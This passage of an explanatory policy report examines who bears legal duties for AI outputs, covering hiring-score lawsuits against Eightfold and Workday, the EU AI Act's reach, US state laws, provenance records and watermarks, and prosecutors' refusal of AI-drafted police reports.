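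The ruling shows that splitting duties along the chain works only if the law covers everyone who handles the information. Fannie Mae turned a code into a false statement about two people, but it had no duties to them under the Act because it fell outside the definitions. Rheingold (2019), who led an association of consumer lawyers, feared that a range of companies would now claim to be mere software suppliers. The National Consumer Law Center's *Data Gatherers Evading FCRA May Find Themselves Still in Hot Water* (2019) reports that three federal appeals courts had been reluctant that year to apply the Act as broadly as it is written.

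Still, *Zabriskie* may help Kistler more than it helps Eightfold. Fannie Mae was going to buy the loan itself. Eightfold isn't hiring anyone but sells scores for employers to use in choosing people, and it would struggle to show that it had any other purpose.

Eightfold's better argument is that nothing passes to a third party, because the employer is running its own analysis with rented software. Whether that holds depends on where the data come from. If a system uses only the applicant's CV and the employer's job description, it works much like a complicated spreadsheet. A system that also adds information from LinkedIn or GitHub, as the plaintiffs say Eightfold's privacy policy confirms its system does, is closer to the companies that Congress regulated in 1970. Eightfold's training data fall in between, because the score draws on what happened to millions of other applicants but may contain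 no outside fact about Kistler herself.

An opinion article, TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), argues that courts should leave the question to legislators instead of stretching decades-old reporting laws. That argument would be stronger if the plaintiffs were asking for a new duty, but they are asking a judge to apply an existing definition that covers "any information" on a person's characteristics. Congress chose that broad definition and can narrow it.

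### What applicants would gain if Eightfold lost

The Act was not designed for ranking every applicant at the start of hiring. Employers usually buy background checks on only the few people they want to hire. If a job draws 1,000 applicants and the employer checks three finalists, it might have to send one or two notices before rejecting a finalist. If a match score is a consumer report and plays a part in every rejection, the employer must send a copy to nearly all of the 999 people it turns down and wait before rejecting them. Software could send the letters cheaply, but handling disputes would require staff.

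Applicants would have trouble knowing what to dispute. Kistler could correct a wrong job title, but she could not easily prove that a 2.5 should have been a 4, because the score is a prediction and her rejection doesn't show how she would have done in the job. The Act also doesn't require agencies to show risk scores and other predictors to people who ask for their files. She might still see her score in the copy of the report that the employer must give her before refusing her, but she would have no general right to get it from Eightfold.

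Pauline Kim, an employment law professor at Washington University, told Kulp that even a win would bring "only limited transparency", probably not enough to make such systems fair. Permission is also a limited safeguard, because an applicant who refuses to let an employer obtain a report can expect the employer to move on to the next candidate.

### The consumer bureau withdraws its view

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which shares responsibility for the FCRA, took the plaintiffs' side in October 2024, when its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024–06* (2024) advised that algorithmic scores for hiring can be consumer reports. It said a developer may be assembling or evaluating information if it uses data from anyone other than the employer receiving the score, including other customers, or if it collects people's data to train a scoring algorithm. On that reading,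 Eightfold's training data alone might be enough to count as assembling or evaluating.

The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, and the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list includes it with dozens of other documents. The bureau said it would issue guidance only when doing so was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Rescinds Dozens of Regulatory Guidance Documents in Major Regulatory Shift* (2025). It told people not to rely on the withdrawn documents and said it would not enforce them, but it did not decide that match scores fall outside the Act. The withdrawn documents also include an opinion that background-check companies need procedures to keep expunged records and duplicates out of their reports, according to NT Lakis, a law firm for employers.

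In the same month the bureau dropped a proposed rule that would have treated many data brokers as consumer reporting agencies, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Withdraws Proposed FCRA Data Broker Rule* (2025). It was still suing a credit agency under the Act in October 2025, as Orrick's *District court allows CFPB's amended FCRA claims to proceed* (2025) reports. But it no longer offers a published view on how the Act applies to algorithmic scores, so judges will decide that question, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers may be the first to decide it for an AI hiring tool.

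### Workday as the employers' agent

In a second case, job applicants are trying to hold a vendor liable under discrimination law. Derek Mobley and other applicants allege that the screening tools in Workday's HR software reject people in ways that discriminate by race, age and disability. Mobley sued only Workday, though the employers would be the obvious defendants.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case against Workday to proceed on the theory that the company was the employers' agent. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that she found it plausible that Workday's customers had handed over their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, and that she relied heavily on how much the software decided on its own. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group action over age discrimination. In March 2026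 she rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over a practice that is neutral on its face but disadvantages older people.

Judge Lin went further in her order of 22 June 2026, Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She rejected Workday's argument that its liability as an agent under California's employment discrimination law depended on whether its customers were liable. She followed a 2023 ruling by the state's Supreme Court that an agent answers directly for what it does on an employer's behalf. She also held that California law can apply to applicants in other states, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters.

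One plaintiff may pursue a claim that the software uses signs of medical leave as a proxy for disability. Judge Lin dismissed another plaintiff's new race claim and struck the theory that Workday was liable as an employer for screening its own staff, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add either. These rulings decide only which claims can go forward, and no court has yet found that the tools discriminate.

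Mobley's lawsuit can hold a vendor responsible for a pattern of outcomes, but he needs statistics on thousands of applicants, which Workday holds. In May a magistrate judge ruled that bias tests Workday had prepared at its lawyers' direction may be confidential, though the underlying facts about how the tools perform are not. Kistler's lawsuit does not need such statistics and would give applicants rights before they are rejected. It would not stop an employer from using a score that accurately reflects each person's history but has a discriminatory effect.

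Vendors also have trouble avoiding both the label of agent and that of reporting agency. Eightfold says it is part of the employer's own system, which makes it sound more like an agent, while a vendor that insists it supplies assessments independently sounds more like a reporting agency. A vendor could avoid both labels if its software only applied rules that the employer wrote, such as rejecting anyone without a nursing licence. That exemption seems right, because the employer would then know exactly why it turned someone down.

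### Where the definitions stop

The FCRA can cover AI reports on people without being amended, as long as a company sells them for decisions about credit, insurance, jobs or similar benefits. It easily covers a tenant-screening score sold to landlords, but not Clearview's match of Lipps, because nobody was deciding whether she qualified for a benefit.

The Act also excludes reports that cover only the sender's own dealings with the person. A former employer that passes on an AI-generated rating of someone's past performance could argue that it is describing its own experience of them, even though the rating came from a system that the new employer has never seen. General-purpose chatbots would probably fall outside the Act as well. If a recruiter asks one to sum up an applicant's reputation, the answer might contain every kind of information the Act lists, but under *Zabriskie* the Act would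 cover the chatbot's maker only if it intended to supply consumer reports.

The FCRA does not cover reports on businesses because it defines a consumer as an individual. A wholesaler that loses a contract over an AI-generated supplier rating has no right under the FCRA to see or dispute the rating, and must rely on its contracts instead. Businesses have some protection when they seek credit, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also covers business borrowers. If a bank refuses a bakery a loan because of a score it bought on the company, the bakery can ask the bank for its specific reasons, but it cannot use the FCRA to make the seller correct a mistake in the score.

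## The case for duties that travel with the output: disclosure, labels and rules based on use

Fannie Mae's software showed lenders a foreclosure that never happened, but the American credit reporting law did not apply because Fannie Mae did not fit its definition of a reporting agency. Any law that assigns duties by role can leave someone out. The alternative is to attach duties to the output, which would carry information about its origin. Anyone who based an important decision on it would have duties to the person affected, even if they had never used the system.

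The EU and a few American states already have rules of this kind. Most of them apply to the output for only part of its path between organizations, and after that the duties again depend on who ran the system.

### Output used in the Union

The AI Act mostly applies to organizations that sell or use AI systems inside the EU, but Article 2(1)(c) also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). The Act's preamble explains why (European Commission, *Recital 22*). A European company could send data to a contractor abroad, have the contractor run a system that would count as high-risk in Europe, and get back only the result, without the system ever entering the EU.

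Data Protection Ireland's *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) contrasts this rule with the GDPR, which mainly applies to foreign organizations that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. The AI Act can apply to a company that has never dealt with anyone in Europe. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it might cover a foreign developer that keeps its system in-house and shares only the results with people in the EU.

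But the output determines only whether the Act applies. The duties still fall on the foreign provider and deployer, and the European organization that acts on the output takes on none.

Okoro and Radeljić (2026) point out in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* that the meaning of "used" is also unclear. The preamble refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", while the article requires only that the output be used there. Suppose a credit agency in Lagos sells a score to a local bank, which forwards it to a lender in Lisbon without telling the agency. The article covers the agency, but the preamble suggests that it should not, because the agency never meant the score to reach Europe. The article is binding, but courts read it in light of the preamble and may hesitate to hold a company to rules it had no reason to expect.

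The place of use matters too. O'Neil (2025), in *AI and Swiss financial institutions*, gives the example of a Swiss bank that uses AI to analyse job applications. The Act could apply if the job is at a subsidiary in the EU, but it doesn't apply if the job is in Switzerland, even when the applicant lives in the EU. A blog post, *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, also argues that a risk to someone in the EU is usually the wrong test for whether the Act applies. On these readings, the rule protects people European organizations make decisions about, wherever those people live.

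*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes a possible way around the rule. If a person abroad reads the system's recommendation, makes a decision and sends only that decision to Europe, the company can argue that the output came from a human. That argument should fail when the person merely passes on the recommendation, because otherwise a company could avoid the Act by having someone sign off on the system's recommendation.

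### A bank that receives a score

Suppose a credit agency in Zurich builds an AI system, uses it to score a woman in Lyon and sells the score to her French bank, which refuses her a mortgage. The agency is both provider and deployer, and Article 2(1)(c) brings it under the Act. According to O'Neil, the provider of a high-risk system such as this one must document it, meet quality requirements, register it and prove compliance when the authorities ask. The deployer must have competent people oversee the system, watch for risks, keep logs and inform the people concerned. The bank does not control the system, so it probably has no duties to the woman under the Act.

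Whether the system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intended, which can differ from what the bank does with the result. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system meant mainly for detecting financial fraud is not a high-risk credit system even if its output later feeds into a credit assessment. A bank could therefore refuse someone credit because of a fraud flag it bought, and the stricter rules for credit scoring would not apply to the system that raised the flag. Under a rule based on use, they would apply.

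The right to an explanation probably doesn't help the woman in Lyon either, since it binds only a deployer that takes the decision itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if the output wasn't decisive, so it is broader than the GDPR's.

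Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organizations' federation, takes this to mean that it gives way whenever the GDPR's right applies. Together, the two laws produce an odd pattern:

| | The score decides the outcome | The score is one factor among several |
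|---|---|---|
| The bank runs its own AI system | The bank explains, under the GDPR | The bank explains, under Article 86 |
| The bank buys the score | The credit agency explains, under the GDPR | Neither law requires an explanation |

A mortgage applicant whose bank buys a score and weighs it alongside her payslips and savings has no right to an explanation, though she would have one if the bank had built the same model itself.

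BEUC wants guidelines that would have deployers explain decisions without being asked, and give reasons if they refuse. This would help people who already have the right to an explanation but would not extend that right to her. An opinion published by the AlgoSoc research programme also predicts that Article 86 will have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR overshadows it.

For smaller loans, another EU law covers this gap. Under the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, borrowers whose creditworthiness is assessed using automated processing of personal data can ask the lender for a human review and a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the automated part. On its wording, the lender must explain because it used the result, no matter who ran the software. If it can't, it has to go back to the agency.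 This is the clearest European example of a duty that travels with an output, but it does not cover mortgages, phone contracts or rented homes.

### An agency that receives a foreign flag

A Belgian benefits agency might receive a fraud flag from a counterpart outside the EU about a man who has claimed benefits in both countries. If the foreign agency used an AI system to produce the flag, Article 2(1)(c) of the AI Act formally covers it as a deployer. But a European regulator has little practical power over another country's ministry and is unlikely to inspect its logs.

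The Act treats a flag from a foreign police force differently. It exempts foreign authorities that act under agreements on police or judicial cooperation, as long as their country adequately protects people's rights. Legislators did not want to cut off the exchange of evidence. Under the same passage of the preamble, European authorities that use such outputs "remain accountable" for complying with EU law. This is a rare mention of recipients, but it creates no new duty and instead refers them to other laws, including existing duties between agencies under data protection law.

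The man cannot get an explanation under Article 86 from either agency, because one ran the system and the other made the decision. He would have to rely on Belgian law, which requires authorities to give reasons for their decisions. That duty does bind the recipient, though the only reason it gives may be that a foreign agency reported him.

### A firm that receives an AI-written report

A manufacturer pays a consultancy for a market study, and the consultancy writes most of it with a chatbot. The chatbot's provider must mark the generated text in a machine-readable way, unless the system only assists with standard editing or leaves the meaning of the user's own text substantially unchanged. The consultancy, as a deployer, must disclose AI text only if the text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Even then, as cdbf.ch explains, the duty does not apply if a human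 has checked the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

A private report to a client therefore needs no disclosure, and the manufacturer has no duties either. Article 86 does not apply, because writing market studies is not a high-risk use. O'Neil reaches a similar conclusion about Swiss banks that send AI-generated emails and presentations to customers in the EU. The Act could apply to them, but its duties are unlikely to matter much in practice.

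The result changes if the consultancy uses AI to rank the manufacturer's staff for redundancy. Systems that evaluate workers can be high-risk, so the consultancy would have a deployer's duties. The manufacturer would still make the dismissals, and the workers would face the same gap as the mortgage applicant. To close that gap, a court would have to find that the consultancy ran the system on the manufacturer's behalf and under its control.

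### When the duties start

The EU postponed much of this in July 2026, a few weeks before the high-risk rules were due to start. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the delay in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reason. The dates are now as follows:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure and marking duties in Article 50 |
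| 2 December 2026 | Marking by generative systems that were on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as credit scoring, hiring, benefits and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The start date of Article 86 is less certain. *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), gave 2 August 2026. The amendment did not change that date, because it postponed only three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems and Article 86 is in another chapter. But the article covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part. The right therefore probably exists but covers no decisions until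 December 2027. Someone refused a loan today could still argue that the Act's list of high-risk uses is enough on its own to make a system high-risk.

If a system is on the market before the high-risk rules start, the Act applies to its operators only once they significantly change its design. A credit agency that launches a system in 2026 and never significantly changes its design could stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely, and arguably outside Article 86 too.

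### American state laws on consequential decisions

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American law on AI in important decisions. Senate Bill 24-205 covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as a person's job, loan, housing, insurance or health care. It defined a substantial factor partly by how the output is used. An AI-generated prediction or recommendation about someone was enough if it served as a basis for the decision, so a bought credit score easily qualifies.

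The law, however, put its duties on developers and deployers, and defined a deployer as a business that uses the system. As in Europe, this raises the question of whether an organization that only receives the output is a deployer, but a recipient in Colorado would have had a harder time arguing that it was not. After an adverse decision, the deployer had to state the main reasons and how far the AI system had contributed, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal. Only the organization that made the decision can do all of this, so if a lender that relied on a score were not a deployer, those rights would have had no practical effect.

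No court will settle the point, because Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect. The narrower replacement, which starts on 1 January 2027, drops the general duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination but keeps notices, explanations, correction of data and human review. It applies when the output of an automated tool materially influences a consequential decision, and it still places these duties on the business that uses the tool, so a recipient would be unwise to assume that it is exempt.

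California's rule is closer to one about outputs. From January 2027, businesses must comply with its privacy agency's regulations on automated decision-making, which apply when a business uses a technology's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. An employer that rejects every applicant whom a recruitment agency's software scored below 60 seems to meet this test, whoever runs the software. To count as human involvement, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recipient can hardly know how to interpret a score if the source sends only the number.

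California's rules do not bind government agencies or most small businesses. The state's privacy law also largely exempts data covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so the rules mostly do not apply to a lender that buys an ordinary credit score.

### What machine-readable marks can do

Marking attaches information to the output itself. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which companies including Adobe and Microsoft founded in 2021. When software that follows the standard creates an image, it attaches a record that can, for example, identify the AI model that generated it. The software also adds a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, and signs the record with a digital certificate. Anyone who opens the file can compute the hash again, and it will no longer match if someone has altered the image without updating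 the record. The signature shows who made the record and that nobody has changed it since, though the record may still be false.

The C2PA record is separate from the picture, so taking a screenshot removes it. A watermark is harder to remove because it is part of the content. Software can slightly change many of an image's millions of pixels without anyone noticing, so the watermark can survive some cropping and compression.

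Text has much less room for a watermark. In 2023, researchers at the University of Maryland published a method that uses a secret key to put, say, half the vocabulary on a favoured list, which changes with every word. The model then chooses favoured words slightly more often than usual, so they might make up 60% of marked text, compared with about 50% of ordinary text.

If a watermark raises the expected share of favoured words from 50% to 60%, a 400-word passage would have about 240 of them instead of 200. Unmarked text would reach 240 by chance less than once in 20,000 passages. A 25-word conclusion would have about 15 instead of 12 or 13, which happens by chance about one time in five. If a consultant rewrites half of the 400-word passage, the expected count falls to 220, which unmarked text would reach about one time in 40. That is too weak to accuse anyone, particularly if a client scans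 hundreds of reports.

A number such as a credit score of 62 can't contain a hidden mark. A file could carry a note alongside the number, but Article 50's marking duty covers only synthetic audio, images, video and text. Even a perfect mark would add little here, because the bank already knows that a computer produced the score and wants to know whether it is right. Likewise, knowing that AI made a fraud flag or a summary doesn't tell the recipient whether it is right. A mark is more useful on a fake photograph because the viewer's main question is whether the scene really happened, and knowing that AI made the picture largely answers it.

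China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, do impose duties on one kind of recipient, online platforms. Companies that generate content must add visible labels and embed data identifying the provider in the file. Platforms must check uploaded files for that data and warn viewers when they find it. If the data is missing but the platform detects other traces of AI, it must label the file as suspected AI content. Article 50 has no such duty to check. National differences can also make a label less portable. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, warn that an AI agent that complies with Article 50 may still break China's rules.

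Gaps will remain inside the EU too. According to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, nobody has to go back and mark content generated before that date. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that the code of practice supporting the marking duties is voluntary. For years, then, the lack of a mark will be almost no evidence that a person wrote a report.

### What a useful provenance record would hold

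A provenance record would give the recipient facts about one result. The example below uses the hypothetical benefits system from earlier, which flagged 585 people, 90 of whom had committed fraud.

| Field | Example entry | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Payroll comparison model, version 4.2 | Find affected cases if that version turns out to be faulty |
| Date and run number | 3 March 2026, run 817 | Recognise a second copy of the same flag |
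| Inputs | Employers' annual payroll totals; no payslips | See which evidence would be independent, and what is missing |
| Threshold | Flags at 70; this person scored 71 | Treat a borderline case with more caution |
| Error rate | Catches 90% of fraud; flags 5% of innocent people; tested where 1% commit fraud | Work out how likely this flag is to be right |
| Human review | A clerk compared names and dates of birth only | See what nobody has checked yet |
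| Contact for corrections | A named team and telephone number | Ask questions and report mistakes |

The error rate needs the most care, because the share of flags that are correct depends on how common fraud is among the people screened. Suppose a system flags 90% of people who commit fraud and 5% of those who don't. If 1% of people commit fraud, about 15% of its flags are correct, but if 10% do, two thirds are. A source that reports only the 15% figure could therefore mislead a recipient who screens a different group. The record should give the detection rate, the false alarm rate and a description of the people in the test. It should also say who ran the test, since a vendor may have tested its system on clear passport photographs, which is a poor guide to how well it works on blurred video.

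The most useful field depends on the case. In Fargo, the entry for inputs would have shown the detectives that West Fargo had searched only the ID photo, while the version number would have been useless to them. After Equifax's coding error, the version number would have been the most useful field for lenders.

The source should already have much of this information. Punzi and colleagues list record-keeping and transparency towards deployers among the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so from December 2027 new systems will have to produce logs and come with information on their performance. These duties currently extend only as far as the deployer. The proposal would require the deployer to forward a page of the information it already holds.

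Otsuka and colleagues show why a general description of the system cannot replace the record. They call a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's training, uses and test results, "a disclosure, not a verifiable credential", because nothing proves that the model in use is the one the card describes. A card also doesn't record individual uses, such as which photograph someone searched on a given day. A digital signature on each record could prove its origin, but a dishonest or careless source can still sign a false record, so someone must be able to compare the records with the source's logs.

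### The comparison with food and medicine recalls

Food law offers a model for corrections. Under the EU's General Food Law of 2002, a food business must be able to name its direct suppliers and the businesses it supplied, but it doesn't need to know the whole chain. If a dairy finds that a batch is contaminated, it notifies the shops and wholesalers it sold to, the wholesalers notify their own customers, and shops find the cartons by batch number. The EU goes further for most prescription medicines by requiring each pack to carry a unique code, which the pharmacist checks before handing it over.

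A benefits agency could keep the same sort of log for flags, recording who sent and received each one. If the source discovered that version 4.2 misread payroll files in March, it would notify its direct recipients, and they would notify theirs. They would identify the affected flags by run number instead of batch number.

Food law also requires a business to start withdrawing food as soon as it has reason to believe the food is unsafe, without waiting for proof. Under a similar rule in Fargo, police could no longer have relied on the match once Lipps's bank records put her in Tennessee, even if they could not rule out that she had some other part in the fraud.

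The comparison with food recalls has limits. A shop can take a carton off the shelf, but a bank that learns of a wrong score has already refused the loan, and the house may have gone to someone else. Recalling an AI output does little good unless the recipient must also reopen its decision, which the Fair Credit Reporting Act does not require. Food defects usually affect a batch, but a false face match may affect only one person, in which case no pattern of complaints alerts the source. A list of everyone who received a fraud flag about someone is also sensitive, so the log should identify the flag by its run number and omit its contents.

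### Lost labels, mixed authorship and trade secrets

The most common objection to labels is that they get lost. People retype, summarise and take screenshots, and a detective may pass on a name by telephone. Marks hidden in files will fail in such cases. A run number is more likely to survive, since a person can read it out or write it in a notebook, and the recipient can use it to ask the source for the full record. A law can also require the source to send the number and the recipient to ask for it before acting against someone. These measures will not help when nobody in the conversation knows that AI was involved, so recipients still need to check the facts.

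Mixed authorship is a harder problem for text. A consultant may draft three paragraphs with a chatbot, rewrite two of them and have software correct the grammar throughout. Any rule that depends on whether "AI wrote" the report will lead to arguments about how large a share counts, and a source can avoid the label by editing a little more. The same problem arises in court with police reports.

It helps to ask what was checked rather than who or what wrote the text. The consultancy could state which figures and references a named person had traced to their sources. The manufacturer can use that statement whether an analyst or a chatbot invented a reference, and the consultancy has no reason to dispute how much of the prose came from software. Checking takes the consultancy time, which may be why so few offer such a statement.

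If most documents carry an AI label, readers soon learn nothing from it. A firm that receives 100 reports, 95 of them labelled, cannot check all 95 and will probably check none. This is a convincing objection to a bare label, but a weaker one to a record that differs from case to case, because a caseworker can rank flags by error rate or look first at those that no human reviewed. Limiting the duty to outputs about identifiable people that feed into decisions about loans, jobs, benefits, arrests and similar matters would also keep the number of disclosures down. Experiments can test whether people read even a good record.

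A source might also use labels as an excuse, writing "created with AI, please verify" on everything and leaving the rest to the recipient. Oppenhoff's *Focus IT&C* (2026) describes a May 2026 ruling in which a Munich court held Google responsible for false statements about two publishers in its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content despite a note that AI had created them. The judgment is not final and concerns damage to reputation, so it does not settle what a credit agency or consultancy owes its customers. But its reasoning suits provenance records well, since a duty to describe an output should add to the source's responsibility for it.

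Most fields in the record give away no trade secrets, although source organizations will object that they do. A version number, a date and a telephone number are no use to a competitor, and the record contains no formula or training data. Error rates are commercially sensitive mainly when they are high, which is a poor reason to hide them from an organization about to act on the result. Thresholds are a fairer concern, because a fraudster who knows that the system flags claims scoring above 70 can aim for 69. The source can send the threshold to the recipient in confidence and leave it out of what the affected person sees, though she should still learn if her case was borderline.

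## The case for letting recipients refuse: police reports and machine evidence in court

A provenance record helps a recipient only if the source sends one. Without it, a prosecutor may not know which sentences in a police report came from software. Trusting the report is risky, and reinvestigating every case would take more staff than any prosecutor has, so the remaining option is to send the report back.

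The argument for a right to refuse is that an organization shouldn't have to vouch for something it cannot examine. Refusal also returns the problem to those who can fix it. Prosecutors can't inspect a vendor's software, but the police can write the report themselves or press the vendor for a version that keeps better records. A recipient can often refuse without an expert, a new law or the source's cooperation.

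American prosecutors already have much of the power to refuse, because they decide which cases to charge. Their offices can also make those decisions open to review. Under the King County Prosecuting Attorney's Office's *Filing and Disposition Standards* (2026), for example, a senior prosecutor must approve every decision to decline a case, staff must record the reasons, and police or victims who disagree may appeal.

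### King County's refusal

In September 2024 the same office, which prosecutes felonies in the Seattle area, told local police chiefs and sheriffs that it would not accept any report narrative that AI had helped to produce. Daniel Clark, a chief deputy prosecutor, announced the refusal in a memo that GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, obtained through a public records request and published in full.

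Clark's first reason was confidentiality. Most AI products did not meet the federal security rules for criminal justice data, and public chatbots such as ChatGPT learn from what users type in. Draft One, a report-writing tool from the body-camera company Axon, did meet those rules, but Clark had other objections to it. The software alone determined which parts of a recording were unintelligible, and it made both large and small errors. It did not save its original draft, record the officer's changes, or track its error rate.

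His example was an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. A busy officer reviewing the report could easily miss that, even though officers must declare under penalty of perjury that their reports are accurate. If the officer then testifies that everything in the report is true, and the defence proves that the colleague was elsewhere, the officer may blame the software, but no draft exists to confirm it. American prosecutors must tell defendants about evidence that a police witness is unreliable, so the mistake could follow the officer into every later case.

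Deleted drafts are a better reason to refuse police reports written with AI than a general distrust of AI, because a prosecutor can watch the video again but can't recover the draft.

Axon replied that Draft One works strictly from the audio transcript, that it had adjusted the model to limit speculation, and that an officer must edit, review and approve every report. That answer depends on the officer's review, which Clark expected to fail.

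The policy appears to still be in effect. A spokesperson defended it in April 2025 in FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use*, the office restated it that June, and there are no reports that the policy has changed since. Clark wrote that the decision applied "for now" and that he hoped the tools would become reliable.

Few offices have publicly followed King County. *AI-Generated Police Reports* (Green, 2025), a brief for a network of elected prosecutors, calls it the first US office to announce such a refusal and notes that nobody knows how others have responded. In the brief, Mary Moriarty, the chief prosecutor in Hennepin County, which includes Minneapolis, says her police partners assured her they would not use AI for reports. Other offices have issued warnings instead. The prosecutor in Wayne County, which includes Detroit,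 urged caution in September 2026, according to *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026). *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reports that the county attorney's office emailed police around Phoenix about disclosing AI.

### From body-camera audio to a police report

Axon is the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, and hundreds of departments use its Draft One software, according to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026). Draft One transcribes the camera's audio and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a narrative. The officer fills in missing facts, edits the text and signs an acknowledgement that Draft One produced it and that they have reviewed it. The officer can then copy the text into the department's records system. The draft disappears when they close the window.

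Because the model works from a transcript, its draft misses anything that happened silently, such as a gesture or a weapon on a table, unless someone mentioned it. The model may also misidentify where the words came from. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) describes a case in which a drafting tool picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background and reported that an officer had turned into a frog.

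Plausible errors in AI-drafted police reports are more dangerous than absurd ones. Police in Australia found a plausible error while testing Draft One on a past case. The draft claimed that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but Fradella and White report that on the recording she had said there were "no threats or anything like that". The officer caught the error by checking the footage, which a prosecutor with a full caseload may not do.

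Small errors can matter too. Green gives the example of police who lawfully stop a driver and see drugs on top of the glove compartment, in plain view. If the report says the drugs were inside it, a court may find the search unlawful. The opposite error could make an unlawful search look lawful.

Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so a police report may be the main account anyone uses to resolve a case. Ferguson (2025) adds in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that reports shape decisions about probable cause and pretrial detention. A defendant may therefore spend weeks in jail before anyone questions the officer about a sentence the software wrote.

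EFF, a digital rights group, quotes an Axon product manager as telling a roundtable "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. This is a strong argument for refusing the reports, since it leaves the defence with less to examine. Keeping the draft would address EFF's worry that an officer caught lying could blame the software, and Clark's worry that an honest officer could not prove the software was at fault.

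Officers who write their own reports don't usually keep early drafts either. But everything in those drafts came from the officer, who can be questioned about it in court, whereas nobody can cross-examine Draft One about why its draft included a threat.

### State laws that require the draft

Two states have passed laws that address part of the problem. Utah's SB 180, passed in 2025, requires a disclaimer on any police report written wholly or partly by generative AI, and the officer must certify that they checked the report for accuracy. California became the second state to require disclosure when its governor signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, according to FlaglerLive.

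California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, goes further. Departments must also keep the first draft, so that judges and defence lawyers can compare it with the final report. Vendors may not sell or share the information that police give to the AI. The law answers some of Clark's objections better than others:

| King County's objection | What SB 524 does about it |
|---|---|
| No draft exists to show who made an error | Requires departments to keep the first draft |
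| Chatbots may spread confidential data | Bars vendors from selling or sharing what police provide |
| Nobody tracks how often the software is wrong | Sets no error rate, but the drafts allow others to study what officers corrected |
| Officers miss small errors | Does little, since a missed error appears in both versions |

The last row is the most important for the affected person. If the software invents a threat and the officer misses the error, comparing the saved draft with the final report will show that the software wrote the sentence, but only the recording or a witness can show that it is false.

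According to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), Wyoming had no law requiring disclosure or retention of drafts in August 2026, while police departments in three of its cities were testing AI for reports and evidence. A prosecutor there has much more reason to refuse an AI-assisted report than one in California.

### Refusing text that nobody can detect

A ban on AI-written reports is hard to enforce if they look like any others. Ian Adams, the criminologist who commented on the Fargo case, and colleagues tested this in *A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report* (2026). They gave 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, to 92 police supervisors who had spent an average of 21.8 years approving reports. The supervisors did not know which reports involved AI, and their guesses were no better than chance.

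Suppose a prosecutor's office receives 1,000 reports, 100 of them AI-drafted, and its reviewers do no better than those supervisors. If they flag half of all reports, they will catch 50 of the AI-drafted ones and wrongly accuse the officers who wrote the other 450. Only 10% of the flagged reports will be AI-drafted, the same share as in the whole pile, so the review won't help the office identify them.

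The supervisors did rate the AI reports lower on accuracy, enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. That result deserves some caution because they rated six qualities. If AI affected none of them and the ratings were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about 26%. All six ratings went against AI, but the same people gave them, so they are not six separate pieces of evidence. The study also measured how accurate the reports seemed, not whether they matched the footage. Supervisors approved about 22% of each kind of report, so their doubts did not lead them to reject more of the AI-drafted ones.

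AI text is even harder to detect when officers mix it with their own. One department using Draft One found that officers combined AI text with material they had produced in the usual ways, according to a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship. Police reports also reuse so much stock language that an officer's own writing can sound automated.

Prosecutors who refuse AI-drafted reports therefore have to rely on records and on the honesty of the police. They can ask each police chief whether the department has bought a drafting tool. They can also add a line to the officer's sworn statement declaring that no AI was used to write the narrative. Neither step would reveal that an officer had used a chatbot on a personal phone, but the sworn line would make lying about it a serious offence.

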